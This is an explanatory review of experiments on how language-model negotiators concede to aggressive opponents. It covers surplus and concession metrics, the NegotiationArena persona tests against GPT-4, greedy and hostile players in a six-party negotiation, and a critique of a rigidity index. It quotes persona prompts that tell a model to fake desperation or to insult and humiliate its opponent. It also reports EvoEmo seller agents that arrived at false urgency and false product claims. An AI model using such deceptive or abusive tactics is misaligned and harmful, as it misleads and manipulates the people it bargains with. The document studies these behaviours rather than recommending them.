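# How language-model negotiators concede to aggressive opponents: the experiments and what they show

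## How concession in bargaining is measured

In bargaining, two parties with partly opposed interests settle the terms of an exchange through offers and counteroffers. Economists have modeled it mathematically since the 1950s, and psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for more than half a century. Since at least 2023, researchers have also studied bargaining by large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models negotiate in ordinary written language over consumer goods or supply contracts, against other models, people or programmed opponents.

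Many of these experiments test whether a model concedes too much to an aggressive opponent. To test this, experimenters need a measure of how much a party has conceded, a standard for how much is too much, and an opponent whose type of aggression is known.

### Limits, room and shares

The simplest case has one seller, one buyer and one item. Each party has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept, which is a minimum for the seller and a maximum for the buyer. With language models, the experimenter usually writes this figure into the model's private instructions. If the buyer's maximum is above the seller's minimum, the range between them is the bargaining zone, and any price inside it leaves both parties better off than no deal. The width of the zone is the surplus that a deal creates, and the price determines only how the parties divide it.

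*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual formulas for each side's share of the surplus. With a seller's minimum s, a buyer's maximum b and a final price p, the seller's share is (p − s)/(b − s) and the buyer's is (b − p)/(b − s), which add up to one. If b is smaller than s, no price is acceptable to both sides, and the right outcome is an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal. The paper's tournament deliberately includes such cases (200 of its 600 product listings), because a model that cannot walk away will accept a losing deal in them.

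Suppose a seller will take no less than 100 and a buyer will pay no more than 160. The seller opens at 180 and the buyer at 90. After some rounds they settle at 150.

| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | 100 | 160 |
| Opening offer | 180 | 90 |
| Room (from opening offer to reservation price) | 80 | 70 |
| Conceded by the time they settle at 150 | 30 | 60 |
| Share of room conceded | 37.5% | 86% |
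| Surplus share | 83.3% | 16.7% |

A concession is a move from a negotiator's previous offer towards the other side's position. The buyer has conceded 60 of the 70 units it had available, and the seller has conceded 30 of 80. The seller gets 50 of the 60 units of surplus.

The share of room conceded, one version of the concession rate, depends on where a party started. Had the buyer opened at 140, it would have conceded only 10 of its 20 units of room, or 50%, and ended with the same poor deal. A seller who opened at 1,000 and settled at 150 would have conceded 94% of its room and still taken 83.3% of the surplus. The rate can therefore be high because a party opened boldly, or low because its opening offer had already given up much of the surplus.

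Other studies measure the pace per round. Bergemann and colleagues divide each concession by the room that remains at that moment. A buyer who always gave up 30% of what remained would bid 90, then 111, then 125.7, then 136, in steps that shrink as it nears its limit. Equal steps, by contrast, show up as a rising rate: moving from 90 to 111 uses 30% of the remaining room, and the next 21 units use 43%. (Their table of metrics glosses higher values as "aggressive bargaining", but on their own formula a higher value means that a party is giving ground faster.)

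The same team measures openings in two ways. It divides the seller's first offer by the seller's reservation price, which gives 1.8 in the example, and it calculates the fraction that the buyer's first bid cuts from the asking price, here 50%. Openings matter because they can act as an anchor, a figure that pulls later offers and the final agreement towards itself. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop at the first figure that looks plausible. The other is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so a high asking price for a house draws attention to the house's good points. An experimenter can test for anchoring in a language model by changing the opening, holding the rest fixed and comparing the final prices, without assuming that either process occurs in the model. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining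 in LLM Negotiators* (2026) does this by varying the initial price and which side proposes first.

### Why the split alone misleads

Surplus share is defined only for negotiations that end in a deal, so the 83.3% won by the seller in the example doesn't account for buyers who walk out. Suppose this seller bargains the same way with many buyers and 45% of them walk out. The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is then 55%, and the seller averages 0.55 × 83.3% = 45.8% of the available surplus. A seller who proposed an even split and always reached a deal would average 50%. The first seller would need a deal rate of 60% to match that, since 0.60 × 83.3% = 50%. In general, a strategy that wins a share x of the surplus in each deal beats a certain even split only if more than 0.5/x of its negotiations end in agreement. Even a seller who took the entire surplus would need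 a deal rate above 50%.

A buyer who values an item at 160 gains 10 units by accepting a price of 150 and nothing by walking away. Accepting is the best move if the seller would never have gone below 150, but it gives up 20 units if the seller would have dropped to 130 under a little resistance. The final price alone doesn't show which was the case.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores negotiators by average surplus, which is the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share on closed deals. Either measure alone can mislead. When GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, closed a deal, it took 36.3% of the surplus on average, close to the 38.7% taken by a mechanical rule that conceded 30% of its remaining room at every offer. But the model closed only 52.2% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible, while the rule closed 99.9%,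 so the model's average surplus was 18.9%, less than half the rule's. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both closed more than 99% of feasible deals, but Doubao took 52.3% of the surplus and Claude took 69.9%.

Researchers studying human negotiators met this problem much earlier. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies and found that hard lines brought better economic results, while soft lines led to better feelings. The size of such an economic advantage depends on whether impasses are counted as zeros or left out of the data. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* cites Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School, who points out that some studies of first offers left out impasses, which skews the findings in favour of aggression.

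In 2025 Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues published *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, a meta-analysis of prices and impasses covering 90 studies and 16,334 participants. Higher openings went with higher final prices (a correlation of 0.62), and ambitious openings produced more impasses than moderate ones. The price results show signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings. After correction the correlation remained, but the price advantage of ambitious over moderate openings was no longer reliably different from zero. The impasse result also remained after correction, though it comes from only seven studies. Two large preregistered experiments by the same team then reproduced both effects, which makes the pattern more believable.

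*A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) shows how much a seller can lose by conceding little. In the experiment, 173 people negotiated by online chat to buy a factory from a seller who was actually an experimenter following a script. The bargaining zone ran from 12 to 30 million euros, and negotiations started from bids of 11 and 31 million. When the seller matched every concession in full, 14.0% of negotiations ended in impasse, compared with 68.2% when the seller returned only a quarter of each concession. Matched concessions meet at 21 million, the midpoint of the zone, so the matching seller could expect about half the surplus or more in 86% of negotiations, or about 43% on average, counting impasses as zero. The hard-line seller reached a deal in 31.8% of negotiations, so the average share would have been below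 43% even if every one of those buyers had paid the full 30 million.

The participants received a flat 15 euros whatever they agreed, so they lost no money by walking away, and people with real money at stake may do so less often. The trade-off between surplus share and deal rate also does not always hold. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, the model with the highest surplus share also had the highest deal rate, so an experimenter has to measure both.

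### Too much compared with what?

"Over-concession" means giving up more than some benchmark requires, and the verdict can change with the benchmark. Three are in common use.

The easiest benchmark to compute is the midpoint of the bargaining zone. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, call it the fair price and measure a settlement's distance from it as a fraction of the zone. In the worked example, the midpoint is 130, so the price of 150 favours the seller by a third of the zone. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution gives the midpoint some theoretical support, since it divides the surplus equally when both sides lose equally from disagreement. But the parties are often in unequal positions, and when limits are private, neither knows where the midpoint is, so a buyer who settles far from it may have bargained sensibly given what it knew.

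A second benchmark is what a rational agent would do with the same information. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model gives the standard answer for two parties who know each other's limits, take turns making offers and lose something with each round of delay. If a gain postponed by one round keeps a fraction f of its value for the seller and g for the buyer, a seller who moves first gets (1 − g)/(1 − fg) of the surplus. When both fractions are 0.9, the seller gets 52.6%, close to an even split. When each round of delay reduces the value of a gain by 10% for the seller and by a third for the buyer, the seller gets 83.3%, which is the seller's share in the settlement at 150. In that case the buyer has conceded 20 units too much by the midpoint standard, but no more than Rubinstein's model predicts for a buyer that impatient.

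Experimenters rarely tell a model how much delay reduces the value of a deal. Deng and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, only a verbal description of its patience and inferred the discount from the prices afterwards. Almost any split is consistent with some pair of discounts, so a benchmark fitted this way cannot show that a model conceded too much.

Private limits make the calculation harder, because the rational agent must infer the other side's limit from its offers. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are hidden, no voluntary and unsubsidised trading procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal, so some impasses would occur even between perfectly rational negotiators. Studies such as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compute a rational benchmark for this setting and compare models with it. Zhang and colleagues warn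 that their benchmark is the best possible play against their particular simulator, and they do not claim that it applies to negotiation in general.

Human players are the third benchmark. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people consistently settled at the midpoint, so the human and midpoint benchmarks agree there. They differ in the factory experiment. Every participant had a profitable offer by the second round at the latest, yet 63 of the 173 negotiations ended without a deal. Mertes and colleagues traced part of this to anger and to the belief that the seller did not want an agreement. A model that calmly took the profitable offer would look soft compared with these people, but it would earn more than those who left. The human benchmark is useful for judging whether a model can stand in for a person, but it is a weaker guide to whether the model played well.

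### Ways to make an opponent aggressive

"Aggressive" covers a mixed set of treatments. A 2022 research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) distinguishes the economic side of bargaining, such as the first offer and the reservation price, from how a party communicates, which can be warm or tough. Methods differ in which of these they change.

The easiest method is a persona prompt, an instruction that gives a model a manner or character. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes one that tells a seller to be "OVERLY STUBBORN and UNYIELDING", refuse almost every offer and use firm language. Because this changes prices and tone together, if the buyer concedes more, the experimenter learns that the combination works, but not whether the refusals or the rhetoric caused it. The result also depends on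 how faithfully the seller's model follows its instructions, so if a persona gains nothing, the model may just have played it badly.

An extreme opening offer is a much narrower form of aggression. Petrowsky and colleagues gave buyers with a limit of 25 million dollars a first offer of 21, 26, 31 or 36 million and changed nothing else about the opening situation, so any difference in the counteroffers is an effect of the first offer. This design does not show how a party copes with pressure that continues for ten rounds.

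A scripted opponent, whose strategy the experimenter's program fixes in advance, can apply that pressure at a constant level. When two language models bargain with each other, a bad result for one may reflect its own weakness or the other's skill. When different models face the same fixed program, differences in their results must come from the models or from chance. Formulas for such programs are older than language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces them to 1998 work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in which the next offer depends on the deadline and the other side's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues have their program set the price before a separate language model puts it into words, so the wording can vary while the pricing rule stays the same. But every finding is relative to the script. A model may do well against a program that concedes a quarter as much as the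 model does each time, and badly against an opponent who bluffs.

Human opponents are the most realistic test because they bluff, improvise and adjust their tactics to what works. They are also the hardest to hold constant, because people differ in how they apply pressure, and someone who knows that the other party is a machine may do so differently from someone who does not.

### Post-training and trained dispositions

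Finding that a model concedes, whether to aggressive opponents or others, does not establish where the tendency comes from. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then shape how it behaves as an assistant or agent through post-training. They train it to imitate examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust it towards outputs that earn a higher reward. In one standard form, the reward reflects which of several answers people preferred. A trained disposition here means a tendency that post-training produced and that persists across prompts, tasks and opponents. Researchers can check persistence by observing the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, found that a model's bargaining style varied far less across six families of simulated opponent than between models. They gave all the models the same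 instructions, however, so they did not test persistence across prompts. It is harder to establish that post-training produced the tendency, because this requires comparing the same model before and after a stage of training, or copies trained on different rewards.

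## Feigned desperation and insults against GPT-4

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, reported that a language model bargaining against GPT-4 could raise its payoff by 20% by pretending to be desperate. The GPT-4 version tested was gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI released in November 2023 and has replaced several times since, but later researchers have reused the paper's games and personas. The 20% figure is also harder to interpret than it looks.

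The team built NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which two models bargain through structured messages. Each message contains private reasoning, a public message and a formal offer. The platform removes the reasoning before passing the rest to the other model. A game ends when one player accepts an offer or the turns run out.

### The three games

In the resource exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each tries to maximize its total, but the two always hold 60 units between them, so one can gain only if the other accepts a bad trade. GPT-4 often proposed such trades itself, for example ten X for three Y to "diversify". In one game it described a total of 29 units as an improvement on its initial 30 in its private reasoning. GPT-4 can therefore lose this game by miscounting, even when its opponent applies no pressure.

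The second game extends the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In NegotiationArena, the first player holds 100 dollars, both players can make counteroffers for up to eight rounds, and either can accept.

The third game is a price negotiation. The seller's reservation price is 40 and the buyer's is 60, in an invented currency called ZUP, so the bargaining zone is 20 wide and its midpoint is 50. Neither player knows the other's limit. The seller opens, and the players have ten turns.

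For the persona test, Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play both sides. The first player always had the standard instructions. The second had either those instructions alone or those instructions plus one of two persona prompts. The "desperate" prompt for the ultimatum game read, "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more dollars." The "cunning" prompt told the model to be cunning and sly in its plan to get more than its opponent, and added, "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." Each of the three versions of the second player played 80 games of each type. The seller always moves first in the price negotiation, so only buyers begged or insulted there.

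### Where the 20% comes from

Bianchi and colleagues give the 20% figure in their abstract but never say which game it refers to. Their results chart has bars for all three games but no printed values, so readers have to infer the game from the other numbers. The design does make clear that the figure compares a desperate GPT-4 with a default GPT-4 in the same seat, both facing a default first player.

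The 20% gain is unlikely to come from the price negotiation. In a separate set of games without personas, GPT-4 as buyer paid 41 on average across the different sellers, a payoff of 19 out of a possible 20. From a similar starting price, a 20% gain would mean paying about 37, which is below the seller's cost. In the resource exchange game, GPT-4 in the second seat gained between 0.6 and 1.4 units on average against other models, with margins of error of 0.5 to 0.8. A 20% rise in gains that small is a fraction of one unit, which would be hard to detect in 80 games. The best guess is therefore the ultimatum game, where the default second player averaged about 49 dollars and a 20% gain would bring it to nearly 60. Bianchi and colleagues also call the ultimatum results the most striking of the three.

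They also write that both personas raised the average payoff and the win rate in every game, but two of their own results contradict this. In the price negotiation, the default buyer already won every time, meaning it paid less than 50, so no persona could raise its win rate. In the ultimatum game, the cunning persona left the average payoff about the same.

### An 82% win rate with no gain in money

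A player wins an ultimatum game by ending up with more than its opponent. Without a persona, the second player almost never won and usually got an even split at best. With the cunning persona, it won 82% of decided games, but its average payoff was still about the same, near 49 dollars. In some games the players reached no agreement or ran out of time, and both got nothing.

The win rate doesn't reflect this because Bianchi and colleagues drop ties before calculating it. An even split (50 dollars each) and a failed negotiation (nothing for either player) both count as ties. The table shows three imaginary sets of 100 games, with counts invented to fit the reported averages. A win brings the second player 65 dollars, the amount the cunning model obtained in a game the team quotes, and a loss brings it 35.

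| Second player | Default | Insulting, some impasses | Insulting, many impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 0 | 67 | 41 |
| Losses | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Even splits | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Impasses | 2 | 18 | 50 |
| Win rate without ties | 0% | 82% | 82% |
| Second player's average payoff | 48.7 | 48.8 | 29.8 |
| First player's average payoff | 49.3 | 33.2 | 20.2 |

In the middle column, the win rate rises from 0% to 82%, but the insulting player earns nothing extra. The first player loses about a third of its money, partly because it concedes more when there is a deal and partly because there are fewer deals. In the last column, half the games fail and the insulting player's income falls by almost 40%, while the win rate does not change.

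The cunning result is evidence that GPT-4 conceded to an abusive opponent, since the second player wins only by pushing the first below an even split. But it is poor evidence that insults help a negotiator. It also doesn't show why some games ended without a deal. The default player may have refused to go on, which would mean GPT-4 had some resistance to abuse, or the cunning player may have kept demanding more until the turns ran out, which would show only that the persona asked for too much.

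Bianchi and colleagues do not describe a similar loss of deals for the desperate persona. Begging may get more than insults from the same opponent because it gives the opponent no reason to break off talks, but the size of that advantage is uncertain, since the payoffs are shown only as bars.

### What the persona prompts changed

Both persona prompts changed the second player's tone and also told it to get more. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 usually opened by offering about half the money, and the default second player tended to accept. In one quoted piece of reasoning, that player called half the money "a very generous initial offer" and accepted. A player following either persona prompt would turn down the first offer and ask again, which might be enough to improve the result.

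One of the quoted games strengthens this suspicion. GPT-4 offered an even split to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, which misunderstood the rules and replied that both of them should give 50 dollars. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and raised its offer to 60. GPT-3.5 repeated the error, and GPT-4 raised its offer to 70. A single transcript can't establish a pattern, but here GPT-4 conceded twice to an opponent that had not begged or insulted it and had only failed to accept.

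The experiment lacks a control in which the second player is told to ask politely for more than it is first offered. If that player had also gained 20%, the feigned desperation would have added nothing. The price negotiation has the same problem, because it doesn't test the insults separately from the low offer. In a printed example, the cunning buyer insulted the seller and opened at 10 ZUP, far below the seller's cost, in a single message.

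The cunning prompt also combines slyness with humiliation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A sly negotiator might flatter its opponent or conceal its limit, whereas humiliating an opponent is openly hostile and probably accounts for some of the failed games.

GPT-4 played both sides, so the results also depend on how well it begs, and a different opponent might have ignored the same plea. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 behaved differently from GPT-4 when they moved first in the ultimatum game. Their opening offers clustered around 10 dollars as well as around 50, so a begging opponent would often have started from a much lower offer. Bianchi and colleagues did not try the personas on them. Later researchers have used ruthless personas in a far larger tournament, and others have run the same kind of games in several languages.

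The dollars and the ZUP existed only in the prompt, so neither side had anything real at stake. The instructions for the resource exchange game also ruled out future rounds, so an insult could not damage a reputation or a later deal. Human negotiators rarely have that freedom, so the experiments understate the risks of using the cunning persona in practice.

### Concessions without an aggressive opponent

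Several other experiments in the same work used no persona, and GPT-4 still gave away money in them, though only in some roles. As a buyer, it paid 41 and took 95% of the surplus. As sellers, all the models got similar prices, and most pairings settled below 50. The sellers did poorly partly because of misunderstandings about the task. In 20% of its price negotiations, GPT-3.5 thought its instructions were to sell for exactly 40, its cost. Large concessions that result from misreading the goal are not caused by a tougher opponent.

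Bianchi and colleagues also reversed the values, setting the seller's limit at 60 and the buyer's at 40, so the right outcome was no deal. The models traded anyway, always at a price above 40. These buyers conceded too much by any benchmark, since they would have been better off walking away.

In another variant, where the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 as buyer answered the seller's opening price with a *higher* offer in 41% of 100 trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. The team attributes this to GPT-4 treating negotiation as meeting in the middle, even when the seller's first price was already a bargain.

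The analysis of anchoring uses 100 price negotiations between copies of GPT-4, with the seller's cost drawn at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. Higher opening prices from the seller tended to go with higher final prices, with a rank correlation of 0.716 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring. However, the sellers chose their own opening prices, and a seller with a cost of 38 has reason both to open higher and to refuse low prices, so the varying costs could explain some of the correlation.

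The same games suggest a simpler explanation for how the first offer affects the last. Each new proposal tended to be close to the average of the previous two, a habit known as splitting the difference. If a seller opened at 60, a buyer replied with 30, and both then followed this rule exactly, the next proposals would be 45, 37.5, 41.25 and so on, approaching 40. In general, with an opening of p₁ and a first reply of p₂, the price approaches (p₁ + 2p₂)/3, so a change in the first reply moves the price twice as far as an equal change in the opening. Real games end before the series converges, and GPT-4 followed the rule only roughly, but an opponent can easily exploit a player with this habit by making an extreme first reply. The cunning buyer's bid of 10 ZUP would be effective against such a seller even without the insult.

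GPT-4 did not always concede. In the classic ultimatum game it accepted nearly any positive offer, as a purely self-interested player should. Bianchi and colleagues then added one turn, so that the second player made the last proposal and the first had to accept it or get nothing. The final choice was the same, yet across 20 trials for each amount GPT-4 refused more often as the offers got lower. In the classic version it sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning, so it may have learned the textbook answer from its training text and failed to apply it to an unfamiliar form. Whether GPT-4 conceded depended a good deal on how it recognised the situation, which a single tendency to concede does not easily explain.

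### Greedy and hostile players in a group of six

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested selfish and hostile players in a setting closer to public planning. Six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. One party leads the project, another provides the budget and holds a veto, and the other four stand to benefit from it, want to restrict it or oppose it. They have to settle five issues, with 720 possible combinations. Each party has a secret score for every option and a secret minimum total it needs. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the leader and the veto holder. Only 55 combinations meet this condition.

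GPT-4 played all six parties over 24 rounds, after which the leader proposed a final deal. In the basic version, the researchers instructed every player to seek a balanced deal and accommodate the others. They then told one or two players to be greedy, which meant maximizing their own score while still aiming for an agreement. In the hostile version, one player scored more if there was no deal, and the researchers told it to isolate another party by pushing for options that party would oppose. They either named a target or let the hostile player choose one.

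| Players | Successful final deals |
|---|---|
| All six compromising | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants to restrict the project | 57% |
| Greedy project leader | 27% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| One hostile party, free to choose its target | 63% |
| One hostile party with a named target | 58% |

Each version was run 20 times, so the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of roughly 14 percentage points. The fall to 27% with a greedy leader is much too large to be due to chance. The other falls, of 16 to 24 points, are less than two standard errors and might not appear in a larger test. The hostile versions also had a slightly stricter rule, because all five parties other than the hostile one had to be satisfied.

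The researchers check the final deal against the parties' secret minimums, and the parties do not vote on it. A failed deal therefore means that the leader's proposal did not meet the others' minimums, and the failure rate is little evidence of how firmly they would have resisted. The contents of the deals are more informative. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the leader's final proposal could over-reward a greedy party at the expense of the others or of the leader itself. When a hostile player had a named target, the target scored lower in the final deal, and the attack worked best when the hostile player's preferences matched those of the leader and the veto holder. A hostile player without a named target was easier to contain, because its proposals so plainly opposed the majority that the others often ignored them and repeated what most parties wanted.

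These GPT-4 players were instructed to compromise, and some of their generosity towards a greedy party came from following that instruction. The comparison shows that one instruction to be selfish can shift the outcome for a whole group. It does not show what GPT-4 would have conceded if the experimenters had not told it what attitude to take.

### Later tests with similar personas

Nobody appears to have published an exact rerun of the begging and insulting personas on models released in 2025 or 2026. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) came closest in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, which tested models from 2024. They used the same price negotiation, with limits of 40 and 60, and gave each side one of seven personas, including a control with no particular character. Six models played 1,737 games, which is consistent with about one game for each combination of two models and two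 personas. The "cunning" persona relied on deception and exaggeration and had no instruction to insult anyone. A separate "competitive" persona applied open pressure.

Their average prices convert into surplus shares as follows.

| Persona | Average price as seller | Seller's surplus share | Average price as buyer | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.54 | 38% | 50.99 | 45% |
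| Desperate | 47.50 | 38% | 46.74 | 66% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 75% | 47.04 | 65% |
| Competitive | 55.96 | 80% | 46.38 | 68% |

Buyers who feigned desperation had an average payoff of 13.3 ZUP, 47% more than the control's 9.0. Sellers who feigned desperation won 44% of games, compared with 33% for the control, but got the same average price. This is another case of a higher win rate without more money.

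The sellers' result may be due to a faulty prompt. The example that Jeon and colleagues print instructs the desperate seller to beg and plead "to lower the ZUP you have to spend", which is a buyer's goal. If they used that wording throughout, they did not test desperate selling fairly.

The same example suggests how begging might work on a model. The seller opened at 80 and came down to 50 while pleading, offering free packaging and claiming to be on its knees. The buyer, playing the competitive persona, at first wrote in its private reasoning that the emotional appeal looked like a tactic to ignore. By the end it wrote that the seller's emotional state suggested "this is truly their bottom line", and it accepted. On this account, the plea worked by misleading the buyer about the seller's reservation price, which was really 40, and sympathy may have played no part. Again, this is one game,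 and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what caused its choice.

Jeon and colleagues count both a failed negotiation and a price of exactly 50 as a draw, and they list an average price of 50 for draws, so their results don't show how many negotiations failed. Their averages also combine results against every kind of opponent. A desperate buyer, for example, faced both altruistic and competitive sellers, whereas Bianchi and colleagues always used a default opponent.

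Not all the models were weak sellers. GPT-4 Turbo, from the same line as the model in the 2024 experiment, sold at an average of 43.73, while GPT-4o averaged 53.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55.05. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 40.07. That figure includes the few games it won, so its average price in the games it lost must have been below its cost. Bianchi and colleagues had found that models did consistently better as buyers than as sellers, but a year later this was true of only some models.

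*EvoEmo* (2025) optimized the emotional strategies of seller agents for payoff. The sellers arrived at high-pressure tactics, such as false urgency and false claims about the product or the demand for it, without anyone writing a manipulative persona for them. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) instead told agents which emotion to adopt. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, while happy buyers did so in 28.91%. This agrees in direction with the failed games of the insulting GPT-4, though the scale is very different. Even the happy buyers usually left without a deal, so other features of the set-up must have made agreement difficult, and anger may reduce deals less where most negotiations succeed.

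## Opening offers and the pace of concession

Researchers can study concessions separately from a persona's tone by tracking only each side's opening offer, how fast it concedes and the figure they agree on.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house against copies of themselves. The asking price is $240,000. The seller's reservation price is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000, so the bargaining zone is $10,000 wide and its midpoint is $230,000. Both sides know the asking price and what three similar houses sold for, but neither knows the other's limit. The paper compares 100 negotiations per model with those of people who had done the same exercise.

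### A curve for the path of offers

The team describes each side's offers with a curve, where x is the turn and y is the offer:

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, so a buyer's curve starts near d − b, climbs, and levels off near d + b. Here d is the centre, b is half the total movement, a sets the pace, and c sets when the curve is steepest. Older formulas for automated negotiators use a single exponent that makes concessions come early or late. Unlike the S-shaped curve, they cannot describe a party that holds still, moves, and then holds still again.

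Two measures come from the fitted curve. Burstiness is a multiplied by b, which is the slope at the steepest point, after the team has rescaled both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across all the fitted negotiations. The Concession-Rigidity Index, or CRI, is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

where T is the number of turns. The quantity 1.32/|a| is the length, in turns, of the stretch between the two sharpest bends in the curve, where offers move at two thirds of top speed or more. (The derivation printed in the paper uses half of top speed, which would make the constant 1.76, but 1.32 is correct for the sharpest bends.) A CRI near 1 means that the movement came in one short burst. A CRI near 0 means that it was spread over the whole negotiation.

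Three hypothetical buyers illustrate what the index measures. Each bargains for six turns around a centre of $230,000. Prices are in thousands of dollars.

| | Buyer A | Buyer B | Buyer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace (a) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half-span (b) | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| First bid | 225.0 | 229.5 | 226.8 |
| Bid after two turns | 226.2 | 229.6 | 228.8 |
| Bid after four turns | 233.8 | 230.4 | 231.2 |
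| Last bid | 235.0 | 230.5 | 233.2 |
| Total conceded | 10.0 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| CRI | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Buyers A and B have the same rigidity, although A gave up the entire bargaining zone and B gave up a tenth of it. Buyer C scores as far less rigid than A, although C conceded less. "Rigidity" is a misleading name for this index, because the index includes *a* but not *b* and so measures the timing of concessions but not their size.

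The paper makes this even less clear by also describing CRI as the share of turns in which a party refuses to concede or repeats an offer, which is a different quantity. An appendix adds a third version that depends on a chosen speed threshold.

### People and models in the house sale

The human data come from an earlier experiment, *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), in which pairs of participants negotiated this house sale 230 times by exchanging only numbers and 178 times by talking over an audio call. Each $1,000 of surplus earned one dollar in bonus pay. The average price was almost the same in both conditions, $229,900 and $229,800, but pairs who talked reached a deal more often (97.2% against 90.0%).

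The model that *LLM Rationalis?* calls "GPT-o4-mini" is OpenAI's o4-mini, the only one of the four that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The table gives the results for negotiation in ordinary language, with the surplus shares calculated from the median prices.

| | Median price | Buyer's surplus share | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
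| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.56 |

Only some of the models yielded, as measured by the index. GPT-4.1-mini had almost no rigidity as a buyer, while GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid as a seller than the people were. Burstiness differed between roles in the same way. Model sellers scored between 0.47 and 0.51, close to the human sellers' 0.51, but model buyers scored between 0.18 and 0.29, compared with 0.39 for human buyers. All these values changed little when the models could exchange only numbers.

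The prices, however, show that the buyer with a rigidity of 0.008 took the whole surplus. Whatever the seller with a rigidity of 0.74 did in its burst, it ended up selling at its own minimum, the lowest price it could accept without taking a loss.

The buyer's figure of 0.008, which the team interprets as over-compliance, may not mean much. GPT-4.1-mini's bids centred on $225,000 and its median deal was also $225,000, so in a typical game the buyer barely moved. When a line is flat, b is close to zero and almost any value of a fits equally well, so the index is close to arbitrary.

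The curve fits are even less reliable when negotiations are short. In the spoken human negotiations, the two sides averaged about 7.6 offers between them, counting repeats, or fewer than four each. Many different curves with four free parameters can pass through the same three points. The published tables also give two different price spreads for the same set of deals, one in the buyer's row and another in the seller's, and the curve cannot explain this discrepancy.

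### Which side gave way

*LLM Rationalis?* reports that every model's buyer "anchored" at $225,000, the seller's floor. A buyer who bids this amount is asking for the entire bargaining zone. If the seller agrees, the buyer gets 100% of the surplus, the most any buyer can get from a seller who respects its limit. The paper calls the bid a failure to assert value or to see how much room there was, but it was the seller who failed to assert value.

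The paper defines "anchor" as the initial offer in one passage and as d, the centre of the fitted curve, in another. For the human participants, it can hardly be the opening offer. The median anchor is $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were opening offers, buyers would typically have started by bidding more than sellers were asking, yet Heddaya and colleagues report early bids as low as $170,000 and early asking prices as high as $270,000. The ambiguity matters little for the model buyers, because a buyer claims the full surplus whether it opens at $225,000 or keeps its bids around that figure.

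The criticism holds in one respect. If a buyer opens exactly at the seller's limit, every later concession reduces its own surplus, whereas a buyer who opens at $210,000 can make several concessions before reaching that limit. GPT-4.1-nano's buyers had an anchor of $225,000 and settled at $228,500, so they gave up about a third of the zone. They might have given up more against a tougher seller, but most of the sellers in this experiment did not take advantage of the buyers' lack of room.

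This is partly because the model sellers, against instructions, often disclosed early the minimum price they would accept, which left them little to bargain with. Unlike the human participants, who would have lost their earnings for doing this, a model loses nothing.

The model buyers may also have fixated on $225,000 because their prompt named it. The buyer instructions printed in the paper come from a second set of games, described below, and give a "target price" of $225,000, exactly the seller's secret limit. The human buyers were told to get as close to $220,000 as possible. If the models in the main experiment were given the $225,000 target, they were following the prompt, and their fixation on that price is weak evidence of how they would bargain without a target.

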